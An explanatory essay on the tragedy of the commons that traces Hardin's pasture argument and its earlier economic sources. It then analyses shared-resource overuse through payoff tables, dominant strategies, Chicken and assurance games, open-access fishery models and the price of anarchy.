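# The Tragedy of the Commons in Shared-Resource and Congestion Games

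## The commons argument and the terms needed to test it

The tragedy of the commons is the argument that people who share a resource will each overuse it, because each keeps the whole gain from extra use and bears only part of the damage. It concerns what economists call common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people from using and which each person's use reduces or worsens for others. Fish in the open sea are the usual example, and others include grazing land, groundwater and crowded roads. The name comes from a 1968 essay by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin. Biologists, economists and political scientists have debated ever since how far the argument holds, and many have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

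### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Hardin describes a pasture open to all. For centuries, war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and cattle below what the land can carry. Once society becomes stable, each herdsman asks what he would gain by adding one more animal. He receives all the proceeds from selling it, so Hardin puts the gain at nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so its owner bears only a fraction of −1. His gain exceeds his share of the loss, so he adds the animal. The same reasoning applies to each further animal and to every other herdsman. Hardin concludes that each man must "increase his herd without limit" in a limited world, and the pasture is ruined. He took the word "tragedy" from the philosopher Whitehead, who used it to mean the remorseless working of things more than unhappiness.

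Pollution has the same structure, except that a polluter puts something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who discharges waste into a river compares the cost of cleaning the waste with his own small share of the harm.

Hardin used the pasture to illustrate an argument about population growth. He thought a welfare state made having a child like adding a cow to the pasture, since parents could pass part of the cost on to everyone else. He expected appeals to conscience to fail because people who heeded them would have fewer children than people who did not, so restraint would die out over the generations. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of those affected. This included taxes and parking meters as well as prohibitions, but for population he concluded that people must give up the freedom to breed.

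Population growth is the weakest application of the argument. The journalist John Tierney objected that parents have to pay to feed, house and educate each additional child, unlike owners who add cattle to a common pasture. A birth is therefore like an extra cow only to the extent that its cost falls outside the family, and Hardin doesn't estimate how much does. Most later writers use Hardin's pasture example without his case for limiting births.

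### Earlier versions, and a different diagnosis

Hardin credited the pasture example to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford political economist who used it in lectures on population published in 1833. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin quotes Lloyd's question: "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" Lloyd had seen that the neighboring enclosed fields looked quite different, and he gave the explanation that Hardin later put into numbers.

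Fisheries researchers came to the problem separately. In 1919 two US government biologists, Gilbert and O'Malley, wrote that an Alaskan canner who spared fish for spawning only left them for his competitors to can. They thought canners who leased their fishing grounds would have a reason to protect the stock.

The Danish economist Jens Warming made the argument even earlier, in 1911, when he compared fishing grounds with farmland. A landowner hires workers only as long as the last one produces at least his wage, and keeps the surplus after costs, which economists call rent. Nobody owns the sea, so fishermen keep arriving until the rent is gone. Warming wanted either an owner or the state to charge a fee for access.

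As Coelho recounts in *Against the Wind* (2013), Danish law let owners of shore land set eel traps in the water next to it and charge others for permission to do so. The fishermen's association wanted to abolish this right, and in 1931 Warming defended it on the ground that the fee kept superfluous fishermen out. Parliament did not abolish the right until 1955. H. Eggert, who translated the 1931 article in *Jens Warming (1931) on Open Access, Pigovian Tax, and Property Rights*, finds that it leaves out time, because it does not treat a resource as a stock of capital that today's users can run down. Warming had little influence abroad, partly because he wrote in Danish. His 1911 paper was not translated into English until Andersen's *On rent of fishing grounds* (1983).

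Economists remember the version by H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott, whom Hardin did not cite. In 1954 Gordon modelled how open entry eliminates a fishery's rent, and in 1955 Scott proposed a single owner with the right to keep others out.

Karpoff, in *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (2021), builds his criticism of Hardin on this older literature. He agrees that herders will overgraze an open pasture but disputes the cause. Hardin blames freedom and growing numbers in a finite world, while Gordon, Scott and later property-rights economists such as Harold Demsetz blame the lack of exclusive rights. Karpoff argues that population pressure is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem, since two fishers racing for the best spot already waste effort, and heavy demand creates no such race in a fishery with one owner. The loss Hardin describes is a ruined pasture, whereas Gordon's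 is the surplus that users waste by competing, which can disappear even when the pasture is still healthy.

Karpoff has the stronger argument about the cause, and Hardin's own arithmetic is the best evidence for it. The herder gains a whole unit and loses only a fraction of one because the herder owns the cow and nobody owns the grass. Population affects this calculation only because having more herders means a smaller share of the damage for each.

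Hardin and Karpoff disagree less about remedies than Karpoff suggests. Hardin accepted private property, "or something formally like it", as the cure for overgrazing. He proposed laws and taxes for air and water because nobody can readily fence them. Karpoff acknowledges that defining and enforcing exclusive rights can cost more than it saves.

### Open access and common property

Hardin's pasture was open to all, but many shared pastures were not. Some English villages practised stinting, in which each herdsman could graze only a fixed number of animals. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (2019), trace much of the later confusion to Hardin's use of "commons" for both open access and common property. Under open access, nobody owns the resource and nobody can exclude anyone. Under common property, a defined group owns the resource, keeps outsiders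 out and sets the terms on which members may use it. They also object to calling the pasture itself a commons, because they use the word for a way of governing a resource. Hardin had therefore analysed a special case, and readers who took it for the general one concluded that only the state or private owners could look after a shared resource. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who won a Nobel Prize in 2009, spent much of her career documenting groups that did so themselves.

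Hardin came to accept much of this. Thirty years after the essay, in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) judged from his critics' writings that his "weightiest mistake" had been to leave out the adjective "unmanaged". He wrote that he and Lloyd had analysed only those commons where a "help yourself" attitude prevails. A managed commons might work or fail, but he still thought that overuse made ruin inevitable in an unmanaged one. His encyclopedia entry for Econlib makes an exception for plenty, since early American frontiersmen could hunt as they liked because game multiplied as fast as they killed it. He also writes there that Hutterite colonies, religious communities in the northwestern United States that share their goods, can rely on shame to keep members in line only up to about 150 people.

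The objection is right about Hardin's vocabulary and what many readers drew from it, but it weakens his reasoning less than it may seem to. Excluding outsiders leaves the members with the same temptation, since each still keeps the proceeds of an extra cow and shares the damage with the rest. In 1976, for example, the United States established an exclusive fishing zone reaching 200 miles from its coast, which kept foreign fleets out. Overfishing continued because, as Karpoff explains, American boats could still compete freely with one another. Common property gives its owners the power to make rules, but restraint depends on whether they make good ones and enforce them.

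### The pasture as a game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player. Suppose only two herders, Anna and Ben, use a pasture, and each has a herd worth 10. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to add one animal. An extra animal brings its owner 4 but does 6 worth of damage to the grass, and each herder bears 3 of that. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first in each cell and Ben's second.

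| | Ben holds back | Ben adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna holds back** | 10, 10 | 7, 11 |
| **Anna adds an animal** | 11, 7 | 8, 8 |

If Ben holds back, Anna gets 11 by adding an animal and 10 by holding back. If Ben adds, she gets 8 by adding and 7 by holding back. Adding is better by 1 in both cases, so she does not need to guess what Ben will do. A choice that is best whatever the others do is a dominant strategy. A choice is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. Ben is in the same position as Anna, so both add an animal and both end with 8.

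That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If Anna alone went back to her old herd, her payoff would drop from 8 to 7. No other cell is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one herder could do better by adding an animal.

The social optimum, the set of choices with the highest total payoff, is the cell in which both hold back, for a total of 20 against 16. Game theorists call holding back "cooperation" or "restraint" and adding the animal "defection". A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which defection is dominant for both players, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The name refers to a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both keep quiet.

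The two herders end up in the worse cell because of external cost, the part of the cost of one person's use that falls on others. Anna's animal does damage of 6, which she and Ben split equally. She compares her gain of 4 with her own share of 3 and adds the animal. If she owned the whole pasture, she would compare 4 with 6 and not add it. This is a simple version of the property-rights economists' argument for private ownership.

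The table also shows a gap in Hardin's arithmetic. He scores the gain from an extra animal at nearly +1 and the total loss at −1. If two herders split that loss, adding an animal leaves its owner better off by about a half and the neighbour worse off by a half. If both add one, the two effects nearly cancel and each herder ends up almost where he began, even though adding is still dominant. For a real tragedy, the damage must exceed the gain but stay below twice the gain, because above that the owner's half of the damage would outweigh his gain. Hardin presumably took it for granted that an extra animal on a full pasture does more harm than good, but his conclusion depends on it.

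A game can have a Nash equilibrium without any dominant strategy. A driver choosing between two roads wants the one that fewer other drivers have taken, so neither road is best regardless of what the others do. Traffic can still settle into a pattern in which no single driver would gain by switching roads. Overuse in such a game depends on what each user expects the others to do, and it may be large, small or absent.

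Hardin never says what kind of game his pasture is. His essay mentions game theory only to point out that nobody can count on winning at tick-tack-toe against a competent opponent, and it gives the herdsmen's calculation without a payoff table or an equilibrium. Readers usually treat the pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits the choice about a single animal but fits the rest of the passage less well. Hardin's herdsmen add "another; and another", so they are choosing how many animals to keep, and he assumes that the gain and loss from each one stay the same as the grass gets thinner. Gordon's analysis implies that herders stop adding animals once the average return only just covers the cost. Grass also grows back, and herdsmen who meet every season can remember who overstocked last year. Each of these facts changes the game, so testing Hardin's argument means working out which game a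 given shared resource presents and whether overuse follows in that game.

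## When overuse is a dominant strategy

To generalize Anna and Ben's example, suppose N herders share a pasture and each decides whether to add one animal. The animal earns its owner b after the expense of keeping it, and does damage c to the pasture. The herders share the damage equally, so every herder loses c/N for each animal added, whoever owns it.

### The range where the tragedy lies

If m of the other herders add an animal, a herder who holds back loses m × c/N. If he adds one too, he gains b and loses (m + 1) × c/N. Adding therefore leaves him better off by b − c/N. The number m has dropped out, so when b is greater than c/N, adding pays whatever the others do and is a dominant strategy. The group gains b from the animal and loses the whole of c, so the animal harms the group when b is less than c. A tragedy needs both conditions:

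c/N < b < c

When b is below c/N, the owner's share of the damage exceeds his gain, so he doesn't add the animal. When b is above c, the extra animals are worth more than the harm they do, and the herders should add them.

If b = 1, c = 2 and N = 10, an extra animal brings its owner 1 and does him 0.2 in damage, so he gains 0.8 by adding it. When all ten herders add an animal, the total damage is 20 and each bears 2 of it, so each ends up 1 worse off than if no one had added one.

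The lower limit falls as the group grows. With a thousand herders, adding an animal is dominant once b exceeds a thousandth of c. If there is only one owner, the lower limit equals c and the range is empty.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes designed a game of this kind for experiments. *The Commons Dilemma Game* (Dawes, 1973) describes a version in which each of ten players gets $20 for cooperating and an extra $100 for defecting, but each defection brings a $120 penalty that all ten share equally. Defecting therefore gains a player $88, because he pays only $12 of the penalty he causes. If all ten defect for this reason, they all get nothing.

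Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, later gave a broader definition that does not require equal shares. Let D(m) be what a defector gets when m people cooperate, and C(m) what a cooperator gets. A social dilemma exists if D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m, so that a defector always does worse by switching to cooperation, and if D(0) < C(N), so that everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. Because each person compares only their own payoffs, the definition is useful when the harms are of different kinds, as when drivers save time and cyclists breathe the exhaust.

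The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defines a many-person prisoner's dilemma partly by k, the smallest number of people who can gain by cooperating even if everyone else does not. In the ten-herder example, k is six. If six hold back and four add, the damage is 8 and everyone bears 0.8 of it, so the six each lose 0.8 instead of the 1 they would lose if all ten added. The four who add each come out 0.2 ahead, and any of the six could gain 0.8 by joining them, so the six need a way to enforce their agreement. They also need to keep newcomers off the pasture. Schelling points out that if enough whalers hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers can make themselves better off.

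### Diekert's table and the reply to it

Scholars dispute whether Hardin's own pasture is a game of this kind. In *The Tragedy of the Commons from a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2012), the economist Florian Diekert wrote the passage out as a payoff table and got a different game. Each herder starts with one cow worth 1 and can add another, which lowers every herder's payoff by a small amount. The table below shows his payoffs with that amount set at 0.2, listing Player 1's payoff first and each other herder's second.

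| | All others hold back | All others add |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 1, 1 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Player 1 adds** | 1.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |

If all the other players add, Player 1 gets 0.8 by holding back and nothing by adding. So adding is not a dominant strategy, and everyone adding is not even a Nash equilibrium. Diekert did not think Hardin had meant this. He concluded that no formal model of the passage could keep all the properties Hardin claimed.

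Carrozzo Magli, Della Posta and Manfredi (2021), in *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, object to the top right cell. There the extra cows of all the other herders cost Player 1 only 0.2, the same as his single extra cow costs each of them in the bottom left cell. If the herders are alike and one cow costs everybody 0.2, nine cows should cost 1.8. They keep Hardin's outcome, in which everyone ends with nothing when everyone adds, and this fixes the cost of each extra cow to each herder at 2/N. For ten herders that is 0.2, and the table becomes:

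| | All others hold back | All others add |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 1, 1 | −0.8, 0.2 |
| **Player 1 adds** | 1.8, 0.8 | 0, 0 |

This is the example with b = 1 and c = 2, except that each herder starts with a cow worth 1. Player 1 now gains 0.8 by adding in either column.

Even the corrected table can mislead, because it treats the other nine herders as if they decided together. The bottom left cell looks like an equilibrium because each of the nine would drop from 0.8 to 0 if they all added a cow. But each decides alone, and one who adds while the other eight hold back goes from 0.8 to 1.6. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues therefore split "all others" according to how many of them add. In their example with three herders, each extra cow lowers every herder's payoff by two-thirds of a unit, and a herder who adds one still comes out one-third of a unit ahead, whether none, one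 or both of the others add.

Both tables imply a total damage of 20 when all ten herders add a cow. In the corrected table, each extra cow does 2. In Diekert's, one extra cow does 2, nine together also do only 2, and the tenth does the remaining 18. His herders can be identical if nine extra cows barely harm the pasture and a tenth destroys it. If each herder decides for himself, the bottom left cell of his table is not an equilibrium either, since any of the nine who hold back would gain 1 by adding. The top right cell, where nine herders add and one holds back, remains an equilibrium. So Diekert is right that universal defection is not an equilibrium on such a pasture, although a pasture like that would be unusual. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues accept that a sudden collapse would change the game, and they suspect that Diekert assumed one without saying so.

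Hardin's wording favours their reading, because he gives every extra animal the same loss of −1. (Dawes pointed out in a footnote that a dilemma requires a larger loss.) But Hardin's word "ruin" is hard to reconcile with any table that shares the damage equally, as an example Dawes used in 1973 shows. Ten men each graze a 1,000-pound bull on a common. An eleventh bull would bring every animal down to 900 pounds, so the man who adds it would have 1,800 pounds of bull instead of 1,000, while the herd's total weight would fall by 100 pounds.

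Now suppose that each further bull takes another 100 pounds off every animal. A man gains 800 − 100m pounds by adding a bull when m others have done so. He gains nothing when m is eight and loses 100 pounds when m is nine, because a second bull would then leave him with two worthless animals instead of one weighing 100 pounds. Adding is not dominant here, because a man with two bulls loses weight on both for each bull the others add. The herders stop at eight or nine extra bulls, but at nine the common carries only 1,900 pounds of cattle, down from 10,000.

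The corrected table hides this problem by letting the lone restrained herder's payoff fall to −0.8, although he had only one cow worth 1 to lose. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues reply that if payoffs cannot go below zero, he gets nothing whether or not he adds a second cow, and the game becomes a weak prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but it is then also an equilibrium for nine herders to add a cow and one to hold back. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues' general proof treats ruin as probabilistic and shows that keeping two cows is better than keeping one as long as no single herder noticeably changes the chance of ruin, a condition that fails near collapse.

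The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote in 1982 that it would be hard to find another passage "of comparable length and fame containing as many errors" as Hardin's. Runge (1984), in *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics*, summarizes the errors, pointing out that extra cattle cost their owner something, that nobody can tell how costly they are to him or to society without more facts, and that freedom in the commons may ruin some herders or none.

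Dasgupta's criticism refutes "without limit" and "ruin to all", but not the argument about a single animal. With b = 1, c = 1.1 and N = 10, adding an animal is still dominant, so all ten herders add one and each ends up only 0.1 worse off. Dominance shows that people will overuse the pasture but not how badly, which also depends on how many animals each of them may add.

### When the gain depends on how many others add

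The gain from adding an animal stayed at 0.8 in the ten-herder example because every animal did the same damage. More generally, let g(m) be a herder's gain from adding when m others add, which is b minus his share of the extra damage his animal does. If g is positive for every m, adding is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as everyone would be better off if all held back. If g changes sign, no herder has a dominant strategy, and an equilibrium is any number of added animals at which no herder would gain by switching.

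The table keeps N = 10 and b = 1 and varies only the damage.

| Damage done by the extra animals | g(0) | g(1) to g(4) | g(5) | g(6) to g(9) | Animals added in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 2 each for the first five, then 20 each | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| 20 for the first, then 2 each | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 or 10 |
| 2 each, except 20 for the sixth | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.8 | 5 or 10 |

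When g starts positive and turns negative, the game is Chicken. The name comes from two drivers who race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both crash. On the pasture, the first five herders to add each gain 0.8 by doing so. A sixth would cause 20 in damage, bear 2 of it and lose 1 overall, so exactly five add. Their total damage of 10 lowers everybody's payoff by 1, which cancels the adders' benefit of 1 and leaves the other five with a loss of 1.

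The game does not determine which five players add. Everyone would prefer to be one of them, but if seven add at once, the damage is 50 and each of the seven is 4 worse off.

Schelling thought this game differed little from the prisoner's dilemma. He plotted the payoff to each choice against the number of people choosing restraint, and showed that raising one curve slightly makes the two cross. Some people then choose restraint in equilibrium, but still too few.

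Whether he is right about a given pasture depends on the damage done below the threshold. Suppose each of the first five animals does only 0.5 of damage and each later one does 20. Again exactly five herders add an animal, but each of those animals brings 1, more than the damage it does, so five is also the social optimum and there is no overuse. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal prove a similar result for goods that need a fixed number of contributors, such as a bridge that can't be built with fewer. In one equilibrium, exactly the efficient number of people contribute.

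Thresholds of this sort may be common. In 1982 the political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward argued that people can normally exploit lakes, rivers, fisheries and the atmosphere up to some critical level without much harm, but that the value of these resources collapses beyond it. Their argument makes Chicken a more plausible model of real commons than Carrozzo Magli and colleagues allow when they limit it to "highly specific circumstances".

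However, a threshold restrains people only if one person's share of the collapse exceeds his gain. With b = 1, the sixth animal must do more than 10 of damage to deter its owner if there are ten herders, and more than 1,000 if there are a thousand. The users also have to know where the threshold is, since a herder who believes he is adding the fourth animal will go ahead even if it is really the sixth.

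In the last row of the table, the sixth animal does 20 in damage and every other animal does 2, so the herders may stop at five. But if someone adds a sixth by mistake, the collapse has already happened, so each remaining herder gains 0.8 by adding an animal, and all ten end up doing so.

When g starts negative and turns positive, the result is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. One example is a hillside shared by ten herders, where the first extra animal breaks the turf. That animal does 20 of damage, and its owner bears 2 of it for a gain of 1, so nobody wants to be first. Once the turf is broken, each further animal does only 2 of damage, so everybody wants to add one. Either nobody adds an animal and nobody loses, or all ten herders add one, the damage is 38, and each is down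 by 2.8.

Herders in this game can sustain restraint without enforcement, but only if each is confident enough that the others will hold back. A herder who holds back avoids a loss of 1 if the other nine all hold back, but forgoes a gain of 0.8 if even one of them adds an animal. He should hold back only if he thinks the chance that all nine will do so is above four in nine. If he thinks they decide independently, he has to be about 91 percent sure that each one will hold back.

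Runge's *Common Property Externalities* (1981) argues that traditional grazing is an assurance problem, not a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, herders overgraze because they can't be sure what the others will do. The paper also argues that small, close-knit groups are most likely to succeed, since assurance depends largely on information and communication.

The model Runge published three years later, in 1984, does not support his claim. Each user chooses an amount to produce, and the best amount may depend on what the others produce, so he is right that no strategy need be dominant. He also claims that users who could count on one another to produce the socially best amount would have no reason to overproduce. But at that amount, each user would still gain by producing a little more, because the others would bear most of the damage. The model's only equilibrium is therefore one in which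 everybody overproduces, whereas an assurance game also has one in which everybody holds back. For restraint to be stable, it must be the best reply to restraint, which on the pasture means that g(0) must be negative. The absence of a dominant strategy does not guarantee this.

Changing the number of users can also turn one of these games into another. Suppose a herder does better by holding back only if at least twelve others do the same. In a group of ten this is impossible, so adding an animal is the dominant strategy. In a group of twenty, universal restraint becomes an equilibrium alongside universal defection. Schelling therefore called the many-person prisoner's dilemma a "truncated dual equilibrium", a game with two equilibria but too few players to reach the better one. Enlarging the group creates the second equilibrium only if the required number stays fixed, not if it is a proportion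 such as nine-tenths of the group.

### Trust or changed incentives

The type of game determines what a remedy has to do. The Alaskan canner of 1919 saw no point in sparing fish that his competitors would then take, a complaint that could come from a player in an assurance game, a prisoner's dilemma or a game of Chicken. If he would have spared the fish once he was sure that the others would too, he was in an assurance game, and a credible promise from everyone would have been enough. If he would have taken the fish even then, he was in a prisoner's dilemma or a game of Chicken, and a promise from his competitors would only have left more fish for him to catch.

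Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, shows how small changes in payoffs turn one game into another. In Anna and Ben's table, adding an animal while the other held back gave a payoff of 11, against 10 for holding back too. Suppose village custom now lowers a herder's payoff by 2 if he adds while his neighbour holds back. The 11 becomes 9, so holding back is the best reply to a neighbour who holds back. But if both add, each still gets 8, against 7 for holding back alone, so mutual overuse remains an equilibrium. The penalty has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which Anna and Ben still have to trust each other to hold back. If the penalty applied to every extra animal, even when both herders added, holding back would be dominant and trust would not matter.

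Dawes observes that rewards and policing use up some of the resources a society is trying to save, and can use more than they save. In the ten-herder example, each herder gains 1 if all show restraint, so a warden whose upkeep takes more than 1 from each herder leaves them worse off than overgrazing does.

In a game of chicken, a herder who trusts the others to hold back will add an animal, so trust alone cannot produce universal restraint. Where use below the threshold does little harm, the problem is deciding who may add an animal. Schelling suggests taking turns, drawing lots, or having those who gain compensate those who don't. If the first five animals do 0.5 of harm each, five herders gain 0.75 and the other five lose 0.25, so taking turns would give everyone an average of 0.25 a season. If the first five do 2 each, taking turns only spreads the loss, and preventing the loss requires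 the same change of incentives as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Mistaking one kind of game for another can therefore do harm, and Carrozzo Magli and colleagues wrote their paper largely out of concern about this. Some economists have argued that climate negotiations become a coordination problem once countries know what level of damage would set off a catastrophe. Carrozzo Magli and colleagues think this is too hopeful. They argue that if the game is really a prisoner's dilemma, talking will not solve it, and that a solution requires a government or another outside party, or patient players who meet repeatedly.

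In experiments, people do not always choose the dominant strategy. Dawes reports one experiment he ran with McTavish and Shaklee, in which groups of eight played a single round for money. Defecting always paid a person $8 more than cooperating, but each person earned $2.50 if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. In dollars this was a prisoner's dilemma, and talking beforehand did not change the payoffs. Yet 72 percent of people cooperated in groups that could talk, compared with 31 percent in groups that could not.

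Dawes argues that such results arise partly because people need some reason to believe that the others won't defect. That belief would make no difference to someone who cared only about the money, since defecting would leave them $8 better off whatever the others did. It matters to people who would rather cooperate as long as others do, and for them the dollar dilemma was an assurance game. Even so, only 72 percent of people in the talking groups cooperated. That rate would be too low to keep anyone holding back on the hillside, where a single animal breaks the turf and each herder has to be about 91 percent sure that each of the others will hold back.

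## How much is overused when each user chooses an amount

A herder who can add only one animal can do only so much harm. Most users of a shared resource choose an amount instead, such as the size of a herd or the number of days to fish. To see how far they go, suppose that N users share a resource and that user i chooses an amount x_i, which can be any number from zero upwards. X is the total of all their amounts. Each unit of use brings its owner 1 − X after costs, so the first units are worth nearly 1 each, and the return shrinks to nothing when total use reaches 1. User i's payoff is the amount times the return:

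x_i(1 − X)

Dawes's example of ten men and their bulls is a version of this game in which each man chooses a whole number of animals. Each bull beyond the tenth takes 100 pounds off every animal, so twenty bulls would each weigh nothing. Twenty bulls therefore correspond to a total use of 1, and the ten the men started with correspond to 1/2.

### Best responses and the equilibrium

Suppose the other users together take Y, so that user i gets x_i(1 − Y − x_i). He gets nothing if he takes nothing. He also gets nothing if he takes all of the 1 − Y that the others have left, because the return has then fallen to zero. Between these two points his payoff traces a symmetrical hump, which peaks halfway, so his best response is

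(1 − Y)/2

A user does best to take half of what the others leave. If they take nothing, he takes 1/2. If they take 0.4, he takes 0.3, and if they take 1 or more, he takes nothing. No amount is dominant, because the best amount depends on what the others take. Even a user who has the resource to himself stops at 1/2, so use does not grow without limit, contrary to what Hardin thought.

Because each user takes more when the others take less, one user's restraint does little to reduce total use. Suppose ten users are in equilibrium, and one of them cuts his use by 0.01 and keeps it there. Once the other nine have adjusted to him and to one another, their combined use is 0.009 higher, so total use is only 0.001 lower. If his fishery was like this game, the Alaskan canner who saw no point in sparing fish was nearly right.

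In equilibrium everyone is at their best response at once. For each user, x_i = (1 − Y)/2 means that 2x_i = 1 − Y, and taking x_i from both sides gives x_i = 1 − X. Everybody's amount is therefore the same, and N equal amounts that each equal 1 − X must be

x_i = 1/(N + 1)

This is the only equilibrium. Total use is N/(N + 1) and the return on each unit is 1/(N + 1), so the total surplus is N/(N + 1)². The surplus X(1 − X) is highest when total use X is 1/2, the social optimum, where it equals 1/4.

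Computer scientists use the term "price of anarchy" for the ratio of the total payoff at the social optimum to the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 1/4 divided by N/(N + 1)², or (N + 1)²/(4N).

| Number of users | Total use | Total surplus | Share of the optimum kept | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.139 | 56% | 1.8 |
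| 10 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 4% | 25.5 |

For large groups, the price of anarchy is roughly a quarter of the number of users, so it has no upper bound. Total use, however, stays below twice the best level, and most of its increase comes with the first few users. As more users join, the surplus keeps shrinking because the already small margin over cost gets even smaller.

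With ten men, the equilibrium is about 18 bulls in total, weighing 182 pounds each. That is about 3,300 pounds of cattle on a common that could carry 10,000. Because the men can't keep a fraction of a bull, they stop at 18 or 19, which is why Dawes's herders added eight or nine to their original ten.

The formula for the price of anarchy assumes that users lose money if total use goes above 1. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, analyse a version in which no payoff can drop below zero. In that version, two users who each take the whole resource both get nothing, but this is also an equilibrium because neither can do better by cutting back while the other uses it all. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite even for two users. This version is a reasonable model of a resource that costs nothing to use, but not of a fishery where boats need fuel, because a fisherman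 who pays for fuel and catches nothing would do better to stay in port.

### Average and marginal return

Suppose ten users are at the optimum, where each uses 0.05 and every unit returns 0.5. If one of them uses 0.01 more, the return on every unit drops to 0.49, but his payoff rises from 0.025 to 0.0294. The other nine lose 0.0045 in total, so the group is 0.0001 worse off.

More generally, a small extra amount of use earns the average return, 1 − X, but lowers the return on all existing use. The marginal return to the group, which is what the extra use adds to the total surplus, is therefore 1 − 2X. Each user counts only the loss on his own units, so his marginal return is 1 − X − x_i. The difference, X − x_i, is the external cost, which is zero for a sole owner. In a large group, each user's own amount is tiny, so his marginal return is close to the average return, and use continues until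 the average return is almost zero.

H. Scott Gordon reached this conclusion after a Canadian government board hired him in the summer of 1951 to study the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024) reconstruct this history from his papers and letters in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. Gordon reported that catches had not risen in years, although the numbers of fishermen and traps had grown substantially. Two years later he explained this with a diagram. The fishery yields the most rent when the marginal return to fishing effort equals its cost, but a man deciding whether to join looks at the average catch he can expect. Men therefore keep joining until the average return equals the cost, which leaves no rent. This corresponds to the game above with very many users, where total use approaches 1 and the surplus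 approaches zero.

Gordon's famous article of 1954 extended the argument to pasture and oil and added some algebra. (He called these resources "common property", although he meant open access.) The fish population P falls as the catch L rises, P = a − bL. The catch depends on the fishing effort E and on the population, L = cEP. Each unit of effort costs q, and he measured the catch in money, so the rent is L − qE. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

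L = acE/(1 + bcE)

When effort is very low, each unit brings in a catch worth ac. Let k = ac/q be the ratio of that value to q, the cost of a unit of effort. Rent is highest when the value of the marginal catch equals q, but under open access effort grows until the value of the average catch equals q. Solving for both levels shows that open access leads to √k + 1 times as much effort as the level that earns the most rent. For example, if the first unit of effort brings in four times what it costs, open access leads to three times the best level of effort. The catch is then 50% larger than at the best level, but the extra fish cost more to catch than they are worth, and the rent is zero.

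In this model more effort always brings in more fish, so the loss comes from the cost of boats and labour. Gordon did not track the fish population from year to year. As Parent and colleagues show, the biologist Milner Schaefer added population growth three years later, and overuse is more dangerous in the resulting model.

Rent can disappear in a fishery without any change in the catch. Alexander's 1982 study of a Sri Lankan village describes fishermen who hauled large beach nets in turn, one net at a time. Twenty to thirty nets would have been enough. A net cost about three times a household's annual income, but a share in one gave its owner a place in the rotation, and newcomers could buy in. By 1971 there were 100 nets, and each was used an average of seven times a year.

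### Newcomers and unequal users

Two users together keep 89 percent of the optimum, while 50 keep 8 percent and 100 keep 4 percent. Limiting the number of users therefore helps a great deal only if the limit is very low.

The table also overstates how well small groups do if joining costs something. Suppose anyone may use the resource after buying a boat for 0.01. With nine users, each earns 1/10² = 0.01, which just covers the boat, so a tenth would lose money by joining. The nine together earn 0.09 and spend all of it on boats, so open entry uses up all the rent with only nine users.

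The complete loss of rent depends on the users being alike. Suppose one skipper knows the grounds well, and everyone else has to spend 0.4 more than he does on each unit of use. If any number of the others may join, they keep coming until the return just covers their extra cost, which happens when total use reaches 0.6. The skilled skipper then uses 0.4 and earns 0.4 on each unit, or 0.16 in all, which is 64 percent of the 0.25 he could earn if he had the grounds to himself. The others earn nothing. Many equally skilled skippers would compete away his rent too, so open access leaves rent only to users with an advantage that few others share.

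### How much users would have to care about one another

All of these users care only about their own payoffs. Apt and Schäfer instead add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to each player's payoff, and define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium.

In Anna and Ben's table from the first section, Anna gains 1 by adding an animal while Ben holds back, and the total falls by 2, from 20 to 18. If her payoff also included half of the group's loss, she would no longer gain by adding the animal, so the selfishness level is 1/2. In the example with ten herders, a herder gains 0.8 by adding an animal and the group loses 1, so the selfishness level is 0.8.

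Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level of the game x_i(1 − X) is infinite, meaning that the optimum is never an equilibrium, however much weight the users give to the total surplus. This is because the total surplus is highest when X is 1/2 and almost flat near that point, so a small increase in use barely reduces it. The optimum fixes only the total use and not how the users divide it, so a user who takes a little more gains a larger share of almost the same surplus.

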